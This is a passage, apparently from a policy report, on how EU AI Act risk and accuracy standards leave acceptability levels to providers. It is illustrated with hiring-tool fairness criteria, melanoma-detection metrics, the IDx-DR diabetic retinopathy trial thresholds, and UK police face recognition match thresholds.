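This is sensible as law, but it complicates the calculation of risk. In product safety, harm is usually uncertain, so its probability is informative. A pump, for example, may fail once in a million hours. A system that monitors employees all day may interfere with every employee's privacy, in which case the probability is close to 100% and the assessment depends entirely on severity. The draft notes that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. A provider could still rank interferences from slight to grave, but the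 ranking would depend on the provider's view of what privacy is for.

The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which allow no interference, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. A provider can assess interference with a qualified right much as a court would, by checking whether those conditions hold. The only acceptable level of risk to an absolute right seems to be zero, but no engineer can promise that a complex system will never fail in a particular way. The provider would still have to decide what probability of failure is low enough to go ahead.

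The longest guidance on this is in an annex. Its headings, as listed in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), include who has a legal duty to respect fundamental rights, how far a right's protection extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference. The annex is informative, which in standards means nobody has to follow it to claim compliance.

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had described these difficulties before the Act was adopted. Orwat, Bareis, Folberth and colleagues, in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined human dignity, privacy and data protection, justice and fairness, and the common good. They argued that each of these has several reasonable interpretations, so an assessor cannot rate a risk to it without choosing one. The choices they considered most critical were

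- which conception of a right or value to use,
- how to quantify risks and add them together, including which metrics to use,
- how to balance values that conflict,
- what level of risk to accept, and
- what to hand over to standardisation in the first place.

The hiring tool raises all of these at once. As in the lending example, equality could mean equal selection rates or equal error rates. The provider has to decide whether a thousand slight intrusions into privacy are worse than one unfair rejection. Checking for discrimination may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which puts equality in conflict with privacy. Only the fourth item on the list concerns a level. The others arise earlier, when the provider decides what to measure, so a committee that added a number to the draft would have to settle them too. Orwat and colleagues worried that such decisions would lack democratic legitimacy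 if the Act spread them across providers and standards bodies, and they wanted open scientific and political debate about them.

### The medical device standard behind the draft

The draft's scope clause comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, with "manufacturers" changed to "providers". The steps are in much the same order, and several of the draft's definitions come from ISO 14971 or related guidance for medical devices.

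ISO 14971 also leaves the criteria to the company. A manufacturer of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, might sort possible overdoses into five grades of severity and five of probability, and mark which of the 25 combinations it will accept. Another manufacturer could mark them differently. The standard requires management to have a policy for setting the criteria, and the policy must take account of regulations, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders.

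Regulators have accepted this arrangement for over twenty years, which is the best evidence that a risk standard without levels can work. In 2022 the Commission cited the current European edition of ISO 14971 under the Medical Device Regulation, knowing that it contained no levels. That weakens the argument that a standard without levels creates no presumption about acceptable risk. The Commission will probably not refuse to cite prEN 18228 solely because it lacks levels. How far the presumption would extend depends on an annex that matches the draft's clauses to the Act's requirements.

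Medical device manufacturers, however, have some help that makers of hiring tools lack. More specific standards set some of their criteria as numbers. IEC 60601-1, on electrical medical equipment, limits the current that may leak into a patient in normal use to 10 millionths of an ampere if the device connects directly to the heart. Committees could agree on that limit because doctors know fairly well what current disturbs a heartbeat, and nobody benefits from the leak. For most devices that carry more than a low risk, an independent body also checks the manufacturer's work before sale. The draft allows other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular AI systems, so similar numerical standards could be written to accompany it, but none yet exist for hiring.

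ISO 14971 also lets manufacturers analyse whether medical benefits outweigh a risk that fails their criteria and cannot practicably be reduced further. A drug pump with some danger of overdose can reach hospitals this way. The draft's table of contents has no separate clause for weighing benefits, although a provider might build them into its criteria.

Leaving out benefits may be wise. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a medical device and can often refuse it, whereas a hiring tool saves the employer time while the applicant bears the risk of an unfair rejection. Large savings for employers would be a poor reason to call that risk acceptable. But if benefits are left out altogether, the provider has to judge a risk in isolation, which Fischhoff and colleagues thought people never do.

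### "As far as possible"

There has already been a long dispute in European medical device law over how far a company must reduce risk. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through safe design. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 instead allowed them to apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule and to consider cost in deciding what was practicable. When the European standards bodies reissued the standard in 2012, they kept the international text but added annexes listing seven points on which it fell short of the law. Two of these were that the Directive left no room for economic considerations and that it required manufacturers to reduce all risks, including those they considered negligible.

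Taken literally, that demand has no limit. A manufacturer can nearly always add one more alarm to a pump, but after a while nurses begin to ignore the alarms, and the pump becomes more dangerous. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 addresses this problem. It still requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible, but defines that phrase to exclude reductions that adversely affect the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer therefore no longer has to add an alarm that makes the pump worse overall. The definition does not mention cost, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer may refuse a safeguard only because it is expensive.

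The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act brought back the old phrase, "as far as possible", without the new definition. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that reducing risk as far as possible in the light of the state of the art was unworkable as a test of acceptability, especially if read narrowly. They said it would neither keep the burden on providers proportionate nor make AI trustworthy.

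They preferred European Parliament amendments that introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. To explain reasonableness, they drew on medical device regulation and the law of negligence. In negligence cases, courts typically ask how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome a precaution would have been, and how useful the activity is. A provider of a hiring tool could ask the same questions about a further round of testing. This test resembles ALARP but is less strict, since the provider could forgo a precaution without showing that its burden was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

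Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the best-known advocates of a flexible test, make a convincing case against the literal phrase, and the history of the medical rules supports it. It is less clear whether reasonableness gives a provider more guidance. Courts make the word workable by deciding many disputes over many years, but nobody has yet litigated the acceptable risk of a hiring tool under the Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw this difficulty and did not want providers to apply the test alone. They wanted judgments of acceptability to have civic legitimacy, with detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

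The adopted Article 9 takes a middle course. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which sounds nearly as strict as the proposal because a feasible measure, such as training a model on ten times as much data, may be ruinously expensive. But one paragraph limits the article to risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information, and another refers to an appropriate balance in implementing the measures. The article therefore gives providers support for considering cost and authorities support for ignoring it.

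The dispute is also only about how far a provider must reduce a risk, and doesn't address whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company might do everything feasible to make a hiring tool fair and still have a tool that is too unfair to sell. Both ALARP and "as far as possible" tell a company when it may stop improving a product. To determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Britain sets a ceiling on risk, and medical device law requires weighing the risk against the benefits. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining the word, and the draft standard leaves the definition to the provider.

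### One hiring tool, two verdicts

Suppose two providers sell hiring tools built on the same model. Both follow the draft faithfully, identify the same hazard in the training data, and retrain the model in the same way. They then run the same trial, in which experienced recruiters interview all 1,000 applicants to see which are qualified. The results below are invented for illustration.

| | Men | Women |
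|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants the tool would invite | 150 | 125 |
| Qualified applicants it would invite | 130 | 110 |
| Qualified applicants it would reject | 70 | 90 |

Provider A decided before the trial that the invitation rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men. It took the figure from a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978. The tool would invite 30% of men and 25% of women, so the rate for women would be about 83% of the rate for men. The residual risk is therefore acceptable, and provider A puts the tool on the market.

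Provider B decided that the tool's rejection rates for qualified men and qualified women must not differ by more than five percentage points. The tool would reject 35% of qualified men and 45% of qualified women. This ten-point gap makes the residual risk unacceptable, so provider B must improve the tool or abandon it.

The companies agree on every number in the table, and neither has measured anything incorrectly, but each can find fault with the other's criterion. Provider A's tool would pass by the same margin if only 60 of the 125 invited women were qualified, which would be worse for qualified women. Provider B's criterion relies on the recruiters' opinion of who is qualified, so if they undervalue women, it will hide some of the discrimination it is supposed to detect.

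The draft does constrain providers to some extent. A provider that accepted an invitation rate for women of half the rate for men, or set no criterion for discrimination, would struggle to reconcile that with the current values of society. Writing the criteria first also makes it harder to choose whichever measure the system passes. However, the draft lets providers update the criteria, which weakens this protection. Updates can have honest reasons, such as complaints from users, but an auditor should be suspicious of one made soon after a failed test.

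Within those bounds both verdicts seem to comply. A standard on bias that the committee is drafting, prEN 18283, might eventually narrow the choice. It contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. The May 2026 version of the risk standard, prEN 18228, incorporates only one other standard by reference, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider could thus follow the risk standard without applying the bias standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, however, describes the risk standard as incorporating the bias standard by reference.

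Discrimination law applies regardless of provider A's verdict. Under EU equality directives, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it objectively, and the directives set no fixed percentage for what counts as a disadvantage. An employer could therefore lose in court for using a tool that fully conforms to the risk standard, which gives employers a reason to ask providers about their criteria. A judge may also end up deciding what the standard left open, but only after the tool has rejected people.

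### Whether an audit can supply what the standard leaves out

Defenders of this kind of standard reasonably reply that companies without documented criteria often use undocumented ones. Every company that sells a hiring tool accepts some rate of unfair rejections, whether or not it has thought about it. The draft requires the company to record its choice, and the evidence for it, in a risk management file. Under the Act, authorities can demand a provider's documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They can then challenge the criterion itself, much as Barnes challenged HSE's limit for new reactors.

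Unlike a fixed number, a procedural standard can also adapt to different uses and change over time. No single level of acceptable risk could suit every high-risk use, and a level that is sensible for hiring today may seem lax in five years. If authorities read enough files from providers of hiring tools, they could publish the range of criteria they find and say which ones they will no longer accept. Numerical limits would then develop from individual cases, as they have in parts of medical device regulation.

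But Barnes could read HSE's figure because HSE had published it. Article 9 does not require providers to publish their acceptability criteria, and a rejected applicant has no right to see the risk management file. Even the draft standard is hard to consult, since DIN sells it from €173.40 and confidentiality rules cover the committee's work. The Ombudsman has asked the Commission for more openness about that work (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

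Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale, and no outside body needs to approve their criteria. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who complains that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. An authority would usually read a provider's file only after a complaint or an incident, and an applicant who never learns why she was rejected is unlikely to complain.

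Even a diligent auditor needs something to compare the criteria with. An auditor who had both files could ask provider A why it ignores wrongful rejections. If provider A had never considered them, the procedure would have helped the auditor find a real failing. If it answered that it had considered them but did not trust recruiters to say who was qualified, the auditor would have to decide whether that reason was good enough. If prEN 18228 were a harmonised standard by then, the burden of proof would be on the authority.

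## Medical diagnosis: how accurate is accurate enough

Doctors can often find out whether a diagnosis was right, through a biopsy or by following the patient over time, whereas an employer rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Medicine should therefore be one of the easier fields in which to specify the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 requires.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with an app advertised as detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 100,000 people used such an app and 200 of them had melanoma, a program that always answered "no" would also be 99.8% accurate, because it would be right about the 99,800 people without melanoma while missing all 200 cancers.

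The claim in the cited news report's headline is narrower: 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer". That presumably means 99.8% of the people the app clears are healthy, a measure known as negative predictive value. This figure is hard to judge without knowing who was tested. The program that always answers "no" matches it too. But if the users were patients referred for suspicious moles, and one in twenty had melanoma, that program would be wrong about 5% of the people it cleared, and 99.8% would be impressive.

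### Three measures, three winners

Models A and B below are invented detectors, tested on the same 100,000 people as the program that always answers "no".

| | Always "no" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 200 | 0 | 180 | 150 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0% | 90% | 75% |
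| Specificity | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Precision | none | 3.5% | 13.1% |
| F1 score | 0% | 6.7% | 22.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 87% |

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of melanomas that the model finds.
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model clears.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Doctors call it positive predictive value.
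- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of sensitivity and specificity.

By accuracy, the useless program comes first. Model B has the best F1 score, and model A has the best balanced accuracy.

Each measure weights errors differently. Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 499 false alarms, because this population has 499 healthy people for every person with melanoma. In a clinic where one patient in ten had melanoma, a missed case would count as much as nine false alarms. The proportion of people with melanoma in the test group determines this weight, so nobody has to consider how bad either error is.

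A developer can instead choose the weight openly, as in the formula for decision thresholds. The next table gives the total harm for three weights on a missed melanoma, counting each false alarm as one unit.

| Weight of a missed melanoma | Always "no" | Model A | Model B | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5,010 | 1,048 | Always "no" |
| 50 | 10,000 | 5,990 | 3,498 | Model B |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,990 | 10,998 | Model A |

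Model A misses 30 fewer melanomas than model B but raises 3,992 more false alarms. It is the better model if a missed melanoma is worse than about 133 false alarms. More testing would make the counts more precise, but it would not show whether a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 false alarms or 200.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider makes when evaluating a model: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result is good enough. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each combines a technical decision with a judgment about which errors matter.

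Researchers can inform the choice of metrics by finding out how much later doctors catch a melanoma that a model missed, how many patients die because of the delay, and how many healthy people have a needless biopsy. A developer can then combine these findings into one score by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that even assuming such a factor exists is ethically controversial, since it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. That is a fair objection to presenting the factor as a fact, but a hospital that buys model B instead of model A still accepts 30 more missed cancers in return for 3,992 fewer false alarms.

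The AI Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider for every use. In its request for standards, the Commission explained that "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing it with the statistical measure of the same name. The provider must list and justify its metrics in the technical documentation, but the Act does not prescribe what form the justification should take.

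Combining several metrics into one score can hide the weighting. The general F-score has a setting, β, that gives missed cases more influence:

F = (1 + β²) × found / ((1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms).

A developer who thinks a missed melanoma is 100 times as bad as a false alarm might set β to 10 in the F-score, so that β² is 100. Model A then scores slightly higher than model B, at 72.2% to 71.6%. But if the developer adds up the errors, weighting them 100 to 1, model B does less harm, with 5,998 units to model A's 6,990. Mathematics can settle which formula matches a stated weighting, and here it is the sum. An auditor who saw only the two F-scores would struggle to work out the weighting the developer intended.

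Reporting sensitivity and precision separately avoids this confusion. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on, but it doesn't explicitly require separate figures for each kind of error. Even with separate figures, the provider must still weigh the errors, because it has to set a minimum for each figure.

Statisticians can contribute most to measuring accuracy. If model A found 180 of 200 melanomas, its true sensitivity probably lies between 85% and 93%. Developers often estimate such a range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many test sets from the same data and seeing how much the result varies. When one patient has contributed several photographs, it can be better to put them all in either the training set or the test set, so that the test measures how the model performs on new patients.

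Deciding which groups of patients the test must cover is harder. Melanoma can look different in different populations, and a dataset with the right mix of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis has to be very large. Results for small groups are imprecise. If a model finds nine of the ten melanomas in a group, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Collecting more cases would narrow that range but costs money, and somebody has to decide which groups to spend it on.

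Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that the Act's high-risk uses are too diverse for prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds to work. Their argument is convincing against a single threshold for both hiring tools and melanoma detectors, but less convincing against a threshold for one well-defined medical use, because the US Food and Drug Administration accepted numerical thresholds for such a use in 2018.

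### The eye-disease trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age, and doctors treat it most successfully when they find it early. IDx-DR, made by the company IDx, checks photographs of the eye for the condition. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye care professional or testing again in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised in any field of medicine.

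*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then photographed the same eyes with a different camera, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the images by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end.

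The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 who had it, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. During the trial, the researchers had recruited people with high blood sugar to get enough cases, so they adjusted the specificity for this. The table gives their main estimates.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level that the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
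| Performance goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Their estimates did exceed those goals, but the formal statistical test was against the lower levels in the first row. The confidence interval for specificity lies entirely above the goal, while the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below 85%.

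Missing data add further uncertainty. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 participants. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is above 75% but below 85%. A system can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the regulator compares the threshold with the best estimate, the lower end of the interval or the worst case. Statisticians can calculate all three, but the regulator has to decide how much doubt about patients' safety to accept.

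### Where 85% came from

The paper's one-line justification is that the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), uses nearly the same words. The researchers designed the trial with the FDA's input on these endpoints. Neither document derives the goals from the harm of a missed case or a needless referral, or mentions any public consultation about them.

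The researchers calculated that a trial would need 149 people with the disease to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%. Distinguishing 85% from 80% would have required more than three times as many. The sensitivity that a trial can rule out therefore depends partly on how many patients the company can afford to recruit.

The FDA weighed the two kinds of error qualitatively. It reasoned that a missed case could delay treatment, but that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test may find it, and that patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. A false alarm leads to an examination the patient should have had regardless. The agency saw no significant risk in that, though it mentioned that needless referrals might lead to "alarm fatigue". It concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, and noted that the application included no specific information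 on patients' perspectives.

This reasoning doesn't lead to the specific minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Suppose a rival system had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Among the trial's 819 participants, it would miss 10 cases instead of 25 and raise about 186 false alarms instead of 65. It would fail the specificity requirement but be the better system if one missed case was worse than about eight false alarms. Someone who believed that a false alarm carried no significant risk would probably prefer it. There may be good reasons for a minimum specificity, such as the limited time of eye specialists, but the FDA's summary doesn't quantify them.

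Yearly examinations also offer only limited reassurance. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. This low attendance is the best argument for offering a test at the doctor's surgery, but it also means that many patients whom the software wrongly clears will not see a specialist that year.

The trial is nonetheless good evidence against the strong claim that no standard can usefully state a level. IDx had to meet accuracy thresholds set in advance, on patients it had not chosen for being easy to diagnose, and a regulator with legal authority over medical devices accepted the result. The weak claim still holds, because measurements alone did not determine the thresholds.

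### What regulators have asked for since

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new class of device, retinal diagnostic software, with rules that later products must follow. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added these rules to the federal regulations in January 2022. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval, from tests under the conditions in which people will use the software. They must also measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, provide training, and have a protocol for judging when a technical change could affect safety. The rules set no minimum for any of these measures.

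Predictive values are a useful addition to sensitivity and specificity because they depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the trial, 73% of the people whom IDx-DR flagged had the disease. Roughly a quarter of all participants had it, partly because the trial deliberately recruited people at higher risk. In a practice where only one patient in ten had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about half the flagged patients had it.

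A separate US rule covers software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious of cancer. As published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, it requires "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" and enough test cases from important groups of patients to estimate performance in each. Here too, regulators have prescribed the method in a general rule and left the level of accuracy to individual decisions.

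Other companies have since entered the retinal class, including Eyenuk with EyeArt in 2020 (Innolitics (2020)) and AEYE Health with AEYE-DS in 2022 (Innolitics (2022)). AEYE Health has tested AEYE-DS in three pivotal studies with more than 1,200 patients (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*). These companies used a procedure in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first system's performance therefore has some influence over later decisions, even without a minimum in the rules.

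IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, tested a successor with a cheaper handheld camera in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial, and the FDA again gave input on the endpoints. Anyone who sets a minimum accuracy for such systems must also specify how to determine who has the disease. In the 2018 trial, Abràmoff and colleagues measured IDx-DR's sensitivity at 87.2% when the Wisconsin readers judged the disease from photographs alone, and at 85.9% when they also counted swelling visible on a separate scan of the retina. Both figures are above 85%, but if the minimum had been 86%, the system would have passed by the first method and failed by the second.

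Researchers outside the FDA have meanwhile drawn on the original numbers. A 2020 study of a smartphone-based system, *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, described 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs that the FDA had "mandated" for retinopathy screening, although they were the goals of one trial. In 2026, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested software for detecting hazards in messages from patients. For software working without a physician, the researchers set a benchmark of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, based on the IDx-DR trial.

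Borrowing a threshold is convenient, and it at least stops researchers from choosing one after seeing their results. But the threshold depends on a judgment about harm that was reasonable for one disease and may be wrong for another. The FDA could tolerate missed cases of retinopathy partly because the disease is slow and patients can take the test again. If software overlooks a message about chest pain, there may be no later chance to catch the error.

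### The doctor as the benchmark

Requiring a system to be as good as a doctor, instead of picking a percentage, still leaves the threshold unsettled because doctors' measured performance varies. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found on average 33%, 34% and 73% of retinopathy cases, judged by the same grading scale as in the trial. A system that matched the lowest average would miss two-thirds of cases, and one that matched the highest would miss about a quarter. The goal of 85% was stricter than all three averages.

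Requiring a system to match the best doctor would be stricter still. That may be sensible for patients who would otherwise see that doctor, but it could prevent other patients from using a system that is better than the care they receive.

The system's role matters as much as the choice of doctor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else is referred only if a general practitioner notices a suspicious mole. They think software that replaced the dermatologists' checks would have to perform better than dermatologists, while software that helped the general practitioners could be less accurate and still improve on current care. The same may be true of triage, where software decides which patients a specialist should see first. But they note that some people might demand more of software than of a doctor,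 because its decisions are harder to contest or because it may be biased.

Calling IDx-DR "autonomous" can be misleading, because it screens people for referral and does not give a final diagnosis, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. An eye specialist examines everyone it flags, so the software completely replaces a doctor's judgment only for the people it clears. Those are the people a missed diagnosis would harm, which is a reason to be stricter about sensitivity than about specificity.

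Many people with diabetes would get no eye examination without the software. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy, half of them see an ophthalmologist, and ophthalmologists detect 73% of the cases they examine. They would find about 37 of the 100 cases. If all 100 people instead took a test with 60% sensitivity at their usual doctor's office, it would find 60. A regulator could therefore have defended a sensitivity threshold well below 85% by comparing the software with current care.

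This supports the view of Fischhoff and colleagues that people accept options and never a risk on its own. A patient whom the software clears might skip a specialist appointment that would have revealed the disease, and researchers could improve the evidence by measuring how often that happens. A comparison with current practice that ignored such effects would make a weak test look better than it was.

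Comparing software with doctors is most decisive when the software is better in every respect. If it finds more melanomas than dermatologists and raises fewer false alarms in every group of patients, people can prefer it without deciding how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. If it finds more melanomas but also raises more false alarms, they have to weigh the two. When software does something that no doctor did before, there is no human performance to compare it with.

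### Europe's missing accuracy standard

European standards bodies have not yet produced a standard that would help with any of this. CEN and CENELEC originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness (a system's ability to cope with errors and changed conditions) in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a framework on trustworthy AI. The draft's scope included "high-level horizontal requirements" (requirements for all sectors) and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists 6 January 2026 as the closing date for comments on that draft.

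The committee has since reorganised the series. By July 2026 Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Accuracy became a separate project, prEN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists no draft for it. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes a standard on transparency.

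StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope of the new part as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", without limiting it to any sector. The scope no longer mentions a method for adapting the requirements to particular uses. A short scope is weak evidence of what the standard will contain, but a standard that applies equally to melanoma detectors and exam scoring is unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the earlier draft to tell providers how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave choices about acceptable errors to the providers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness, makes the related complaint that the planned standards did not yet offer even a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose, although the Commission recognised in its request that providers need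 at least that.

The draft standard closest to medical imaging is prEN 18281, on evaluating computer vision systems, which was open for public comment from 27 March to 26 May 2026 (LSD's *prEN 18281*). It defines evaluation methods and gives guidance on how to choose them, carry them out and interpret the results. iTeh Standards forecasts publication in March 2027. A provider of a melanoma detector could use it to measure sensitivity properly, which would be valuable even if the standard did not set a minimum sensitivity.

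Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises providers in a non-binding guide to meet minimum accuracy levels set in advance. IDx had to do much the same, but the FDA helped set the goals for IDx's trial, whereas a European provider may have to find a defensible level by itself.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology (measurement) institutes. These benchmarks would not set a level of accuracy either. The provision's stated purpose is to address "the technical aspects of how to measure" appropriate levels of accuracy, which leaves open what level is appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

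A shared benchmark would still be useful. If every provider of melanoma software tested it on the same photographs, hospitals could compare products directly, and no provider could improve its figures by choosing easy cases. But good results on stored photographs may not carry over to a clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's use of newly trained staff to take the photographs, and partly to its comparison of the software with experts who judged the disease from better and wider images.

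## Police face recognition: where to set the match threshold

In the autumn of 2024, British police raised the match threshold of their national face recognition system, then restored the old one a month later. The software and the database stayed the same, so the episode shows the difference between what a laboratory could measure and the decision people had to make about the threshold.

The system searches the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. These searches are retrospective, meaning police make them after an event, whereas live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera.

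### From similarity scores to candidates

Officers start with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with the template of each face in the database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring images as candidates. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

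The match threshold is the lowest score an image can have and still be listed as a candidate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a value between 0 and 1. Without a threshold, the software always returns somebody, so if the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. A high threshold removes most of these false matches, but it also removes some true ones, because a blurred picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp picture of a stranger.

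Face recognition software produces a similarity score, not a probability, so police cannot put the score directly into the formula that sets the threshold by weighing the harm of each type of error. They first need tests showing how often the software errs at each threshold. They also cannot copy a threshold from other software, because each algorithm has its own scale.

### What the laboratory measured

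The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software (Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, version 5.5) for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes using photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search a gallery of about 180,000 images. The gallery consisted almost entirely of custody photographs and had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It contained another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

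With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. In the table, "person found" is the share of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the gallery. The other columns give the share of searches that returned at least one false match when the person was not in the gallery.

| Threshold | Person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
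|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the gap between white subjects and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. The size of the ratio is less certain. News outlets reported that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women, whose rate was 0.1%. But the rate for all white subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself, which suggests that a single volunteer produced every false match among them.

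When the threshold was raised to 0.90, nobody was falsely matched, which ended the inequality in false matches, but an inequality in missed matches appeared. The software found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects.

### A month at the higher threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reconstructs the episode from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a laboratory review for the Home Office that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to the documents.

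The share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the old threshold was restored the following month. The public learned of the bias in December 2025, when the Home Office published the test results. The data protection regulator had learned of it only about a week earlier and called this disappointing (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)).

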